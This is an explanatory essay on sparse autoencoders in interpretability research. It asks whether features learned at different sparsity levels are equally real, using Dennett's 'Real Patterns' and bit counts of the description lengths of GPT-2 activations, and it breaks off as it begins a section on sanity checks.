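# Sparse autoencoders at different sparsity levels: are their features equally real patterns?

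## What is being chosen when a sparse autoencoder's sparsity is set?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs each state of the larger network as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, and researchers then try to describe what each item represents. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. The method grew out of neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers in the 1990s represented natural images as sparse sums of simple elements.

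An SAE almost never rebuilds the state exactly. The trainer chooses how many items it may use at a time, and so how much of the state it leaves out, and different choices can produce different lists. More than one of these lists may be right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that two patterns seen in the same data at different tolerances for noise can both be real. Whether his argument applies to SAEs depends on what exactly the trainer is choosing.

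### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small models whose activations had 512 and 1,024 numbers.

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated properties of the text, which makes the network harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property that researchers take the network to represent, such as the text's being in French. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more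 that are nearly at right angles. Each feature can therefore have its own direction. Features then interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few features are present at once.

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

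Nobody has proved either hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report good evidence that some concepts have linear directions and that others do not. They also note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. So a list of sensible-looking features does not by itself show that the network is built the way the hypotheses describe.

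### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients f, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrices E and D and the offset vectors b and c are learned. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero and leaves none negative. Each entry of f is the coefficient of one latent, a unit of the SAE, and the corresponding column of D is that latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus the constant c.

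All the directions together make up the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 entries.

Earlier papers often used "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for the thing in the network that it might capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the unit a "latent". This distinction matters when asking what is real, because a latent exists once the SAE is trained, whether or not it matches a feature of the network.

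Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible on average over a large body of text. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, and leaving aside auxiliary terms, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that rises as the description becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input.

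In an invented example, the activation at "Canada" has a squared length of 100. It consists of 8 units along "country", 5 along "North America", 2 along "starts with C", 2 along "noun", and a remainder of squared length 3 that no latent captures. These parts are all at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the total (64 + 25 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 100). A description that uses only the latents for "country" and "North America" has a squared error of 11, and adding the other two latents reduces it to 3. If S counts active latents, the loss is 11 + 2λ for the short description and 3 + 4λ for the long one. The long description has the lower loss when λ is 1 (7 against 13), and the short one does when λ is 10 (31 against 43). The switch comes at λ = 4 because each extra latent removes 4 units of squared error. In general, using a latent on an input lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared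 error by more than λ.

The example holds the dictionary fixed, but real training learns the directions along with the coefficients. Suppose "country" and "North America" often occur together in roughly the proportion 8 to 5. A single latent pointing along their blend would recover 89 of the 100 units. Adding "noun" as a second latent would bring the error down to 7, compared with 11 for separate "country" and "North America" latents. The blend does badly on "Japan" or "Ohio", where only one of the two concepts is present. Which dictionary has the lower average loss depends on how often such tokens occur, on the width, and on how many latents a description may use. Changing the sparsity can therefore change which latents are learned, as well as how many are active at once.

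### Setting λ and setting k

There are two ways to fix the sparsity. The older one is to choose λ and accept whatever L0 results.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of active latents, because that number changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Early SAEs such as those of Cunningham and colleagues instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients. Because L1 penalises the size of coefficients as well as their number, it pushes every coefficient below the value that would best reconstruct the activation. Training could also reduce the L1 penalty without making the SAE sparser, by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate, so trainers usually hold each direction to length 1. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalises the number of active latents itself. Each latent has a threshold below which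 its coefficient becomes zero, and the thresholds are learned using an approximation to the slope of the average loss.

The alternative is to fix the number of active latents directly. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled this method up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. BatchTopK, a variant by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so k is the average number of active latents per input. Their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

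Choosing k also sets λ implicitly, even though the trainer never picks a value for it. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats the fixed k of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the penalty weight that would produce the same solution if the constraint were removed. TopK implies a separate λ for each input, while BatchTopK implies one λ for the whole batch.

λ has no meaning that carries from one network to another, either. To compare methods fairly, Bussmann and colleagues tuned the λ of JumpReLU SAEs until their L0 came close to 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 small this took values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, it took 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. A λ of 0.005 thus gave about 32 active latents on Gemma and would have given fewer than 16 on GPT-2. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because λ is a price in units of squared error: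 double every number in the activations and the squared errors quadruple, so λ must quadruple too if the same latents are to stay active.

### The frontier, and what width does to it

When many SAEs of the same width are trained at different values of λ, plotting their reconstruction error against their L0 gives a falling curve. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) shows such a plot for GPT-2 small, in which L0 falls and error rises as λ grows. The curve of the lowest error attainable at each L0 is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and a particular SAE's pair of L0 and error is its operating point. The two-latent and four-latent descriptions of "Canada" are small-scale examples of operating points, at (2, 11) and (4, 3).

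Researchers have mostly used the frontier to compare designs, counting one kind of SAE as better than another if it has a lower error at every L0. That is reasonable as engineering, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that each latent tracks one feature. When Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAEs separate the meanings of words like "space" (the cosmos, or a gap between teeth), the older ReLU design scored higher than JumpReLU and TopK, which other researchers had developed to improve the frontier.

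Each width has its own frontier. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of width and k, with error measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. By this formula, an SAE with about 131,000 latents and k = 32 should have an error of roughly 0.42. Doubling k to 64 lowers the error to about 0.37, while keeping k at 32 and widening the dictionary to about 16.8 million latents lowers it to about 0.30. So a low error at a low L0 may only mean that the dictionary is very wide. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, but nobody would learn anything from it.

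### Rate and distortion

Engineers who design image or sound compression face the same kind of tradeoff. The rate is the number of bits in the compressed description, and the distortion is the error that remains after decoding. Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the minimum rate needed to keep distortion within any chosen limit.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, apply rate-distortion theory to SAEs by imagining a sender and a receiver who both have a copy of the trained SAE. The sender encodes an activation and transmits only the coefficients, and the receiver decodes them. The distortion is the squared error. They use L0 as the rate, which is convenient but counts active latents rather than bits.

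The difference can reverse a comparison. To transmit one active latent, the sender must say which latent it is and how large its coefficient is. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put the cost of a whole description at no more than about

L0 × (B + log₂ width)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each coefficient. Take B = 7, the value in their own example. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents each active latent costs 7 + 14 = 21 bits, and a description with 32 of them costs 672. In a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents each one costs 27 bits, and a description with only 26 of them costs 702. By L0 the wider SAE gives the sparser description, and by this reckoning the longer one. The formula is an upper limit, since a clever code gives frequent latents short names, and it leaves out the cost of sending the dictionary. But it is enough to show that L0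 tracks bits reliably only among SAEs of similar width.

### Width, seed and the price of a latent

Any comparison of SAEs at different sparsity levels has to hold width fixed, partly because wider SAEs tend to split latents. Where a narrow SAE has a single latent for "bank", a wider one may have separate latents for investment banks and river banks. If L0 and width changed together, we couldn't tell which had altered the latents.

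The random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights and often the order of the training data, is harder to deal with. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in seed often share fewer than half of their latents, and the frequent, easily described latents tend to recur while the rare ones vary. So if an SAE with an L0 of 30 and another with an L0 of 100 share half their latents, we can't tell whether sparsity affected the overlap without knowing how many latents two SAEs with the same L0 share.

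Suppose someone has taken care of all this and trained two SAEs of equal width on the same network, one at a high λ and the other at a low one. Each may be the best possible by its own loss. To compare them overall, one has to evaluate both with the same λ, and which SAE scores better depends on that λ, as it did for "Canada" at 4. Rate–distortion theory does not settle which λ to use, because it gives the shortest description for each level of distortion and takes the level as given. In practice people pick a sparsity setting that has worked before (Barez and colleagues report that k between 32 and 150 is common), and most of the literature treats the choice as neutral, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that there is one correct L0. What could justify one λ over another? If nothing does, what follows about the features that each SAE appears to find?

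## What did Dennett say about patterns seen at different noise levels?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is about beliefs. People are good at predicting each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, but philosophers disagreed about what this success shows. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were structures in the brain, as real as cells or viruses. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. Dennett argued for a position in between, using the simpler case of black and white dots with varying amounts of noise.

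Dennett did not think that a precise definition is enough to make something real in any interesting sense. His example was his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. It can be defined as exactly as a centre of gravity, but nobody has a use for it, whereas physicists use centres of gravity because they help to represent real forces. An SAE's latents are also well defined once training ends, so we need some further reason to treat them as real.

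### The bar-code frames

Dennett's program printed ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so a clean frame would show five black squares with white gaps between them. He called this pattern bar code. The program also changed some dots at random: 25% in frame A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. The squares in D are almost perfect. In F each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody can see any squares.

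Dennett resisted saying that bar code is present but hidden in F just because we know how the program made the frame. He thought of a pattern as something that an observer could at least in principle recognise. To make "in principle" precise, he asked how many bits it takes to send a frame. The sender can always go through the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this the bit map. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. The pattern in frame D is real because the sender can say "bar code" and list a few exceptions, which takes far fewer bits than the bit map.

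The description has to come from a system that can describe any frame. Otherwise the sender could call the frames A to F and transmit one letter. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names of up to 900 bits, which saves nothing. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE, with one latent for each activation, would be such a naming scheme. A pattern can also exist without being visible to us. If we rewrote frame B in hexadecimal, with each digit standing for four dots, we would struggle to tell it from a random series, but the short description would still exist.

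Dennett took this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than itself. Gładziejewski (2025) notes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that the length of the shortest possible description is not computable. So finding a short description shows that the data contain a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't rule a pattern out.

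### What the noise costs in bits

Dennett gives no lengths for these descriptions, but we can work them out. Suppose the receiver already knows that the pattern is bar code and that a share p of the dots depart from it at random. An efficient code spends log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits on each dot that fits the pattern and log₂(1/p) bits on each dot that doesn't, so the rarer outcome costs more. The average cost per dot is the entropy of the noise:

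H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

Listing the errors in a frame therefore takes about 900 × H(p) bits. In frame A, about 675 dots fit the pattern and take 0.415 bits each, while the other 225 don't fit and take 2 bits each, for a total of about 730 bits. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives the same formula and adds log₂(n + 1) bits for telling the receiver the error rate in a string of n digits, which is about 10 bits for one of these frames.

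| Frame | Noise | Expected wrong dots | Bits to list them | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The saving must exceed the bits needed to state both the error rate and bar code itself. In frame E, 67 bits of the saving remain after stating the error rate, so bar code is real there only if the sender can state it in fewer than 67 bits. Whether that is possible depends on the language that the sender and receiver share. But Dennett describes each frame as a window on a much larger body of data. With ten times as many dots at the same noise level, the saving would be about 766 bits, and bar code would take no longer to state. So, given enough data, bar code counts as real at any noise level below 50%.

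These figures depend on an efficient code, and Dennett does say that the description must be "suitably encoded". Listing the exceptions by their dot numbers, as he does for illustration, would take about 10 bits each. The 90 exceptions in frame B would then use up the whole 900 bits, and the 225 in frame A would take 2,250.

The figures also depend on the noise being random, but it came from a pseudo-random number generator. Dennett remarks in a footnote that such a generator is a little subroutine, which anyone can rerun to get the same digits. Even frame F might therefore be described in far fewer than 900 bits as "bar code, altered by this subroutine from this starting number". Strictly by his test, F would then contain a pattern, though nobody could find it by looking at the dots. His verdict on F still holds for descriptions that consist of "bar code" and a list of exceptions.

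### Three attitudes to noise

Dennett thought people want different things from a description at different times. If we want frame A exactly, we need "bar code" plus a full list of the exceptions. If we care how much noise there is but not where it falls, "bar code with 25% noise" is enough, and frames A and C then show the same pattern even though their wrong dots differ. We may also ignore the noise and just say "bar code".

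Only the exact description can be compared fairly with the bit map, since the others leave something out. Someone who receives "bar code with 25% noise" and adds fresh noise gets a frame that looks like A but differs from it in about 37.5% of its dots. If they print a clean bar code instead, they get only 25% of the dots wrong, even though the result looks less like A.

If matching the statistics were enough, pure noise would also have a short description. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review piece on a collection of Dennett's essays, gives the example of coin tossing, which one can model by tossing a coin. "Dots at random, half of them black" would describe frame F in a few bits, and the test could no longer distinguish F from the other frames. So we must apply the test to exact descriptions, even if the description we later use leaves out the errors. Someone who reads an SAE's active latents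 and ignores the reconstruction error is using a description that leaves out the errors.

### Jones and Brown

Dennett imagines that Jones sees bar code in frame E and accepts that he will be wrong about 33% of the dots. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but wrong about only 5% of the dots. The two bet on the next dot, each seeking odds that allow for his own error rate, and both get rich. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his own pattern takes much less work to use, so he can make more bets, and that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

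Dennett sides with neither Brown nor Jones, and the bit counts help explain why. Listing Brown's errors takes about 258 bits, and listing Jones's takes about 823. Brown's whole description is therefore shorter only if stating the extra order he found takes fewer than about 566 bits.

Suppose that bar code takes 30 bits to state and each error rate takes 10. Jones's total is then 863 bits. Brown's total is 598 if his extra order takes 300 bits, and 888 if it takes 590. His description is shorter than Jones's in the first case and longer in the second, but both descriptions are under 900 bits either way, so both patterns are real. Brown's pattern would not be real on this frame only if the extra order took more than about 600 bits.

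Dennett says only that any description more efficient than the bit map describes a real pattern, and that some descriptions will be more efficient than others. Several patterns can therefore pass his test, and it doesn't rank them, unlike the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models. Under that principle, as Gładziejewski explains, the best model is the one with the lowest total when its length is added to the length of the data given the model.

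With ten times as many dots, Brown's list of errors would be about 5,657 bits shorter than Jones's. If Brown's extra order is a fixed rule, his whole description will also be shorter once there is enough data. Jones's pattern will still pass Dennett's test despite this larger gap, and by a wider margin than before.

A mathematical result could support the objection that Brown is at least closer to the full truth about the dots. According to The Bactra Review, James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi proved that the smallest model with all the predictive power available from a signal is essentially unique. If we require all that predictive power, the result excludes Jones's model, but Jones doesn't require it because he has decided that further accuracy isn't worth the work.

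### Why the choice is pragmatic

Dennett says the choice between a compact description with a lot of noise and a longer one with less might depend on how quickly and reliably we can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort we can put into detection and calculation. People seldom make this choice deliberately, because evolution has built much of it into their senses and culture has added more. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time while an anteater averages over a whole area full of ants.

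Scientists also trade accuracy for simplicity. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists treat people in markets as perfectly rational and perfectly informed. Dennett thinks that a simple model can be worth having even when its error rate is high.

Dennett's longest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider, for example, is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than updating every cell, but the prediction fails if other cells that are on get in the way. In principle, one can build a computer out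 of gliders and have it play chess. An observer who knew this could predict the grid by looking for good chess moves, instead of updating some ten trillion cells.

The rule of this game has no noise. Errors appear only when someone describes the grid in terms of gliders or chess moves, and each description has its own errors. An SAE's situation is closer to this than to the dot frames, because the activation is a definite vector and the reconstruction error depends on which SAE one uses to describe it.

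### Refinement and rivalry

The dispute over frame E is milder than Brown makes it sound, because his pattern is a refinement of Jones's. Brown accepts bar code and adds something to it, so he can recover Jones's pattern by dropping the addition, and Jones could adopt the addition if he thought it worth the trouble.

Measurements of sea level give a scientific example. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, describes how oceanographers find several patterns in the same global data. The simplest is an ellipsoid that bulges at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. On top of it they find broad hills and valleys that they attribute to uneven gravity, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Smaller variations come from tides, currents and weather, such as a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Each added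 pattern makes the description longer and leaves less noise, and nobody has to reject the ellipsoid to accept the hills. (McAllister himself goes further and argues that if any pattern in data is real, all are.)

Dennett's stronger claim rests on a different case, in which Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Each attributes beliefs and desires to her and predicts her behaviour well. Brown and Jones agree in outline but not in every detail, and they disagree about which parts of her behaviour belong to the pattern and which are noise. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself, and Jones that she won't.

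If she does, Brown seems to have been right about her. But Brown has been wrong before, for instance about whether she would order the steak or the lobster, and he attributed those failures to noise. Jones can explain his failure here the same way. If each man is right in some of their disagreements, and neither can find anything in the record that would improve his own interpretation, then these successes don't show whose account is closer to the truth.

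Dennett accepts that a closer look at Ella just before her death would have favoured Brown. But it would have meant examining the mechanisms behind her behaviour, and both men had chosen to ignore that level of detail for the sake of practical prediction. Dennett concludes that two interpretations could differ substantially, even in what they predict, while "nothing deeper would settle the issue", which would leave the choice to the observer.

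Refinement doesn't support this conclusion. Brown and Jones can disagree about how much detail is worth having in frame E without disagreeing about what is there. Dennett's stronger indeterminacy requires conflicting interpretations, neither contained in the other. In a footnote, he recalls an even purer case, in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but take it to be two different Turing machines (idealised computers). They disagree only about which of its actions are errors, and he thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

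Dennett does not accept every interpretation. Someone who defends a reading of Ella by supposing that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates has probably misread her. Nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers describe, even though their system is also elaborate.

The Ella case is an imagined example of something Dennett thinks could happen. He grants that in many such disputes one interpretation may eventually handle new cases better, and denies only that this must happen in all of them.

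The observer may also be able to use both patterns instead of choosing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival patterns are each wrong about 20% of the dots in a 900-dot frame. They disagree on 20% of the dots, and each is right in half of those cases. Where they agree, they are wrong only 12.5% of the time. Someone who knows both patterns can therefore tell which predictions are safer, even without knowing which pattern will be right the next time they disagree. Listing the errors takes about 650 bits with one pattern and about 571 with both, so the second pattern is worth stating if doing so takes fewer than about 78 bits. This doesn't make either pattern the correct one, but their disagreements can be useful information.

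For SAEs, the distinction depends on how the latents change with sparsity. The four-latent description of "Canada" refined the two-latent one by keeping "country" and "North America" and adding two more latents. If a sparser SAE instead learns a single latent for a blend of "country" and "North America", it divides up the activation differently, and the two SAEs may be rivals. Dennett's stronger claim applies to SAEs only if such differences in how they divide up activations are common and there is no other basis for choosing between the SAEs.

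### Davidson's thermometers and Fodor's hidden process

Donald Davidson, another philosopher of mind and language, accepted that two interpretations of a person could both be right, but he found this no more troubling than having two temperature scales. He gives a similar example in a passage that appears in *A Defense of Derangement*. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options relative to each other, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because they are the first three numbers multiplied by 15, minus 32.

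Dennett thought Davidson's comparison with temperature scales was flawed, because Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same weather never conflict, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do. Two SAEs differ as harmlessly as two temperature scales if the only difference is that one has directions twice as long and coefficients half as large, but not if they reconstruct the same activation differently.

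Fodor's objection is more fundamental. He would count the pattern of beliefs as real only if a cleaner version of it existed in the brain and the noise came from things like lapses in performance and mistakes in observation. The bar-code frames were produced in a similar way, since the program generates a perfect bar code and then adds noise.

Dennett answered with another set of frames, which he made in almost the opposite way. He began with black dots scattered around five centres, densest at each centre and thinning out on either side, so there were no edges. Then he repeatedly placed a narrow slit, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed the dots inside it to match the majority. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like bar code with noise, although no clean bar code had ever existed.

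A careful observer could tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the edges in the later ones are more often a dot or so out of place. Dennett said it can still be rational to call both bar code. He thought beliefs might resemble the later frames, with many small processes in the brain adding up to an approximate order that no single process contains. He argued that evolution can produce order in this way, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics even though those principles aren't written down anywhere in the bird.

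Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, draws a related distinction between noise that interferes with a once-clean signal and noise that is there from the start, like the hiss in a sound recording. He says Dennett's argument needs the second kind, but the bar-code frames have the first. If the bar code was there before the noise, it makes little sense to ask whether it is really there.

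Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that an SAE has one correct L0 fits Fodor's view. It makes most sense if the network builds each activation from a definite set of features, whose number an SAE can get right or wrong. If features are more like the edges in the later frames, there may be no such number. But even if the network does build activations this way, other descriptions of them could still be real. Jones and Brown can both pass the bit-map test on frame E whatever produced the dots, so Fodor needs a further argument to show that only the pattern in the program counts as real.

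## Do learned features and leftover error behave like pattern and noise?

Dennett tests a pattern by comparing the pattern plus its exceptions with a bit map, and Jones shows his pattern's value by betting on it. Both the comparison and the bet have rough counterparts in an SAE.

### Matching the terms

The bit map corresponds to the raw activations, written out one number at a time. Each dot in the bit map takes exactly one bit, but the numbers in an activation are real numbers, so the length of the list depends on how finely the sender rounds them. The list may also be fairly compact already. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as a kind of compression, which would make the raw activation a shortened record of the features.

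The pattern corresponds to the dictionary together with the latents active on each input. Jones can state his whole pattern once, by saying "bar code", but an SAE's description has a fixed part (the dictionary's directions) and a part that changes with every token (which latents are active, and how strongly). The dictionary is therefore more like a vocabulary than a pattern. A single latent, such as one for French text, is closer to what Dennett had in mind because it recurs throughout the data. But the bit count applies to the whole feature set, which can pass the test even if some of its latents save no bits.

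The noise corresponds only loosely to the reconstruction error. A dot is either right or wrong, but a reconstruction can be wrong by any amount. Dennett's program also picked the wrong dots at random, and an SAE's error may not be random.

Betting is the hardest part of the comparison to carry over. Jones bets on a dot before he sees it, but the encoder receives the entire activation before the decoder rebuilds it. A good reconstruction shows that a short description of the activation was accurate, not that it predicted something unseen. Predicting the network's output, or how removing a latent will change that output, would be closer to Jones's bet.

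Someone could be right about a feature's direction and still be wrong in every prediction about what the matching latent does. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny network whose features were known. For 22 features, Bal found a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of these latents never became active when their feature was present, and in a badly trained one 17 didn't. Removing such a latent has no effect on the output. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a matching latent, and one of those was inert, but 7 latents are too few to support a general rate.

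### Counting the bits for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their upper limit of L0 × (B + log₂ width) bits to a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. At 7 bits for each coefficient and 14.6 to identify each active latent, the description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for the raw activation's 768 numbers at 7 bits each. They also considered the opposite extreme, where every stored activation has its own latent and only one latent is active at a time. They set the number of latents equal to the number of possible 128-token texts and reported a description length of 13,993 bits.

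That last figure looks like a mistake. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so naming one text of 128 tokens takes about 1,999 bits. Multiplying this by 7 gives 13,993, but the formula adds the 7 bits for the coefficient, which gives 2,006. By the formula alone, a scheme that only names each activation would use fewer bits than the bit map. It loses this advantage once we count the dictionary, which in this scheme contains the whole bit map.

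The dense extreme also fails, because at 21.6 bits per latent, an SAE of this width with more than 248 active latents needs more bits than the raw activation. Many settings between the two extremes need fewer bits than the bit map.

Ayonrinde and colleagues admit that their comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are lossless. Dennett's test applies to exact descriptions, so the SAE's description length has to include the bits needed to send the error.

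Assuming the error is bell-shaped and spread evenly over the 768 numbers gives a rough estimate of the bits saved. Cutting a number's variance to a fraction u of its original value saves ½ log₂(1/u) bits at the same rounding. With u = 0.07, that is 1.92 bits per number, or 1,473 per activation. Describing the latents takes 1,405 bits, so the exact description is only about 68 bits shorter than the bit map. The formula also counts bits for the order of the latents, which the receiver doesn't need, so the sender can save roughly another 300 bits.

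| Description of one GPT-2 activation | Bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 5,376 | nothing beyond rounding |
| Active latents only | 1,405 | 7% of the variance |
| Active latents plus the error | about 5,000 to 5,310 | nothing beyond rounding |
| Name of a stored activation | 2,006 | the dictionary, which contains the bit map |

The SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits at the same rounding. Even if the SAE saves just 68 bits per token, the savings would offset the dictionary's size after two million tokens, and trainers commonly use hundreds of millions.

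So this SAE probably passes the test, but not by much. An error of 7% makes it sound like the nearly clean frame D, which a sender can describe in less than a tenth of the bit map. In fact it saves between 1% and 7% of the bit map, which is closer to frame E with its 33% noise. (Coarser rounding would raise the percentages.)

The SAE could also pass the test and still give a description much longer than the shortest one. GPT-2 computes each activation from the text, so a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 would need only the text, at about 16 bits per token. Like the rule of the Game of Life, this description is exact but doesn't help anyone see what the activations represent.

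### Is the error random?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear regression could predict an SAE's error from the activation. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

The regressions explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. They explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, and less of it for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0. Larger SAEs also did badly on most of the tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly.

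The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, so some of the error points along the activation. Engels and colleagues showed that the regressions were not only correcting for this. If that were all they did, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity with the activation close to 1 (1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles), but it was about 0.5.

These results show that the error has structure, but they don't yet show that anyone could describe it in fewer bits. Brown has to predict a dot without seeing it, whereas the regression starts from the activation, which already contains whatever the SAE missed. Suppose a network filled 50 directions with random numbers and an SAE ignored them. A regression could predict that part of the error perfectly, even though nobody could compress it. The regressions do suggest that SAEs neglect some directions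 much more than others.

Training another SAE on the error gives more direct evidence. Engels and colleagues took an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, and split its error into the part that a regression could predict and the remainder, which they called nonlinear error. The two parts were about the same size. New SAEs explained about 46% of the variance of the predictable part and 41% of the nonlinear part. The latents for the predictable part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.

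This is much like what Brown did with frame E. It is a refinement because one could keep all the latents of the original SAE and add the new ones. That does not settle whether the new latents would save more bits than they add.

The nonlinear error may be harder for any SAE to capture. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, though it fell when L0 rose. When Engels and colleagues used a better method to choose the latents for each activation, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They think some of the nonlinear error may consist of nonlinear functions of features, in which case a fuller description would need something other than more latents.

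The network's later layers respond to both kinds of error. When Engels and colleagues added either kind back to the reconstruction, the model's next-token predictions improved roughly in proportion to its size. They also cite Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that SAE errors harm those predictions more than random changes of equal size. Other researchers later found that this difference disappeared when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. The error therefore affects the model more like a real difference between activations than like random noise.

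Some of the error depends on what the SAE's training data covers. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), researchers trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These left less error than general-purpose SAEs, and a regression could predict a smaller share of the error that remained. That suggests the general-purpose SAEs were missing directions that an SAE could have learned. Researchers haven't settled where the rest of the error comes from. Papers also use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so their figures are not always comparable, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

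An analyst who uses an SAE and ignores its error is therefore in Jones's position. At least part of that error has structure that someone like Brown could find, but as with Jones, this doesn't make the analyst's pattern unreal.

### Would random latents do as well?

Researchers seldom judge an SAE by counting bits, and usually look at its explained variance, whether people or language models can make sense of its latents, and whether the latents help detect or change things in the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

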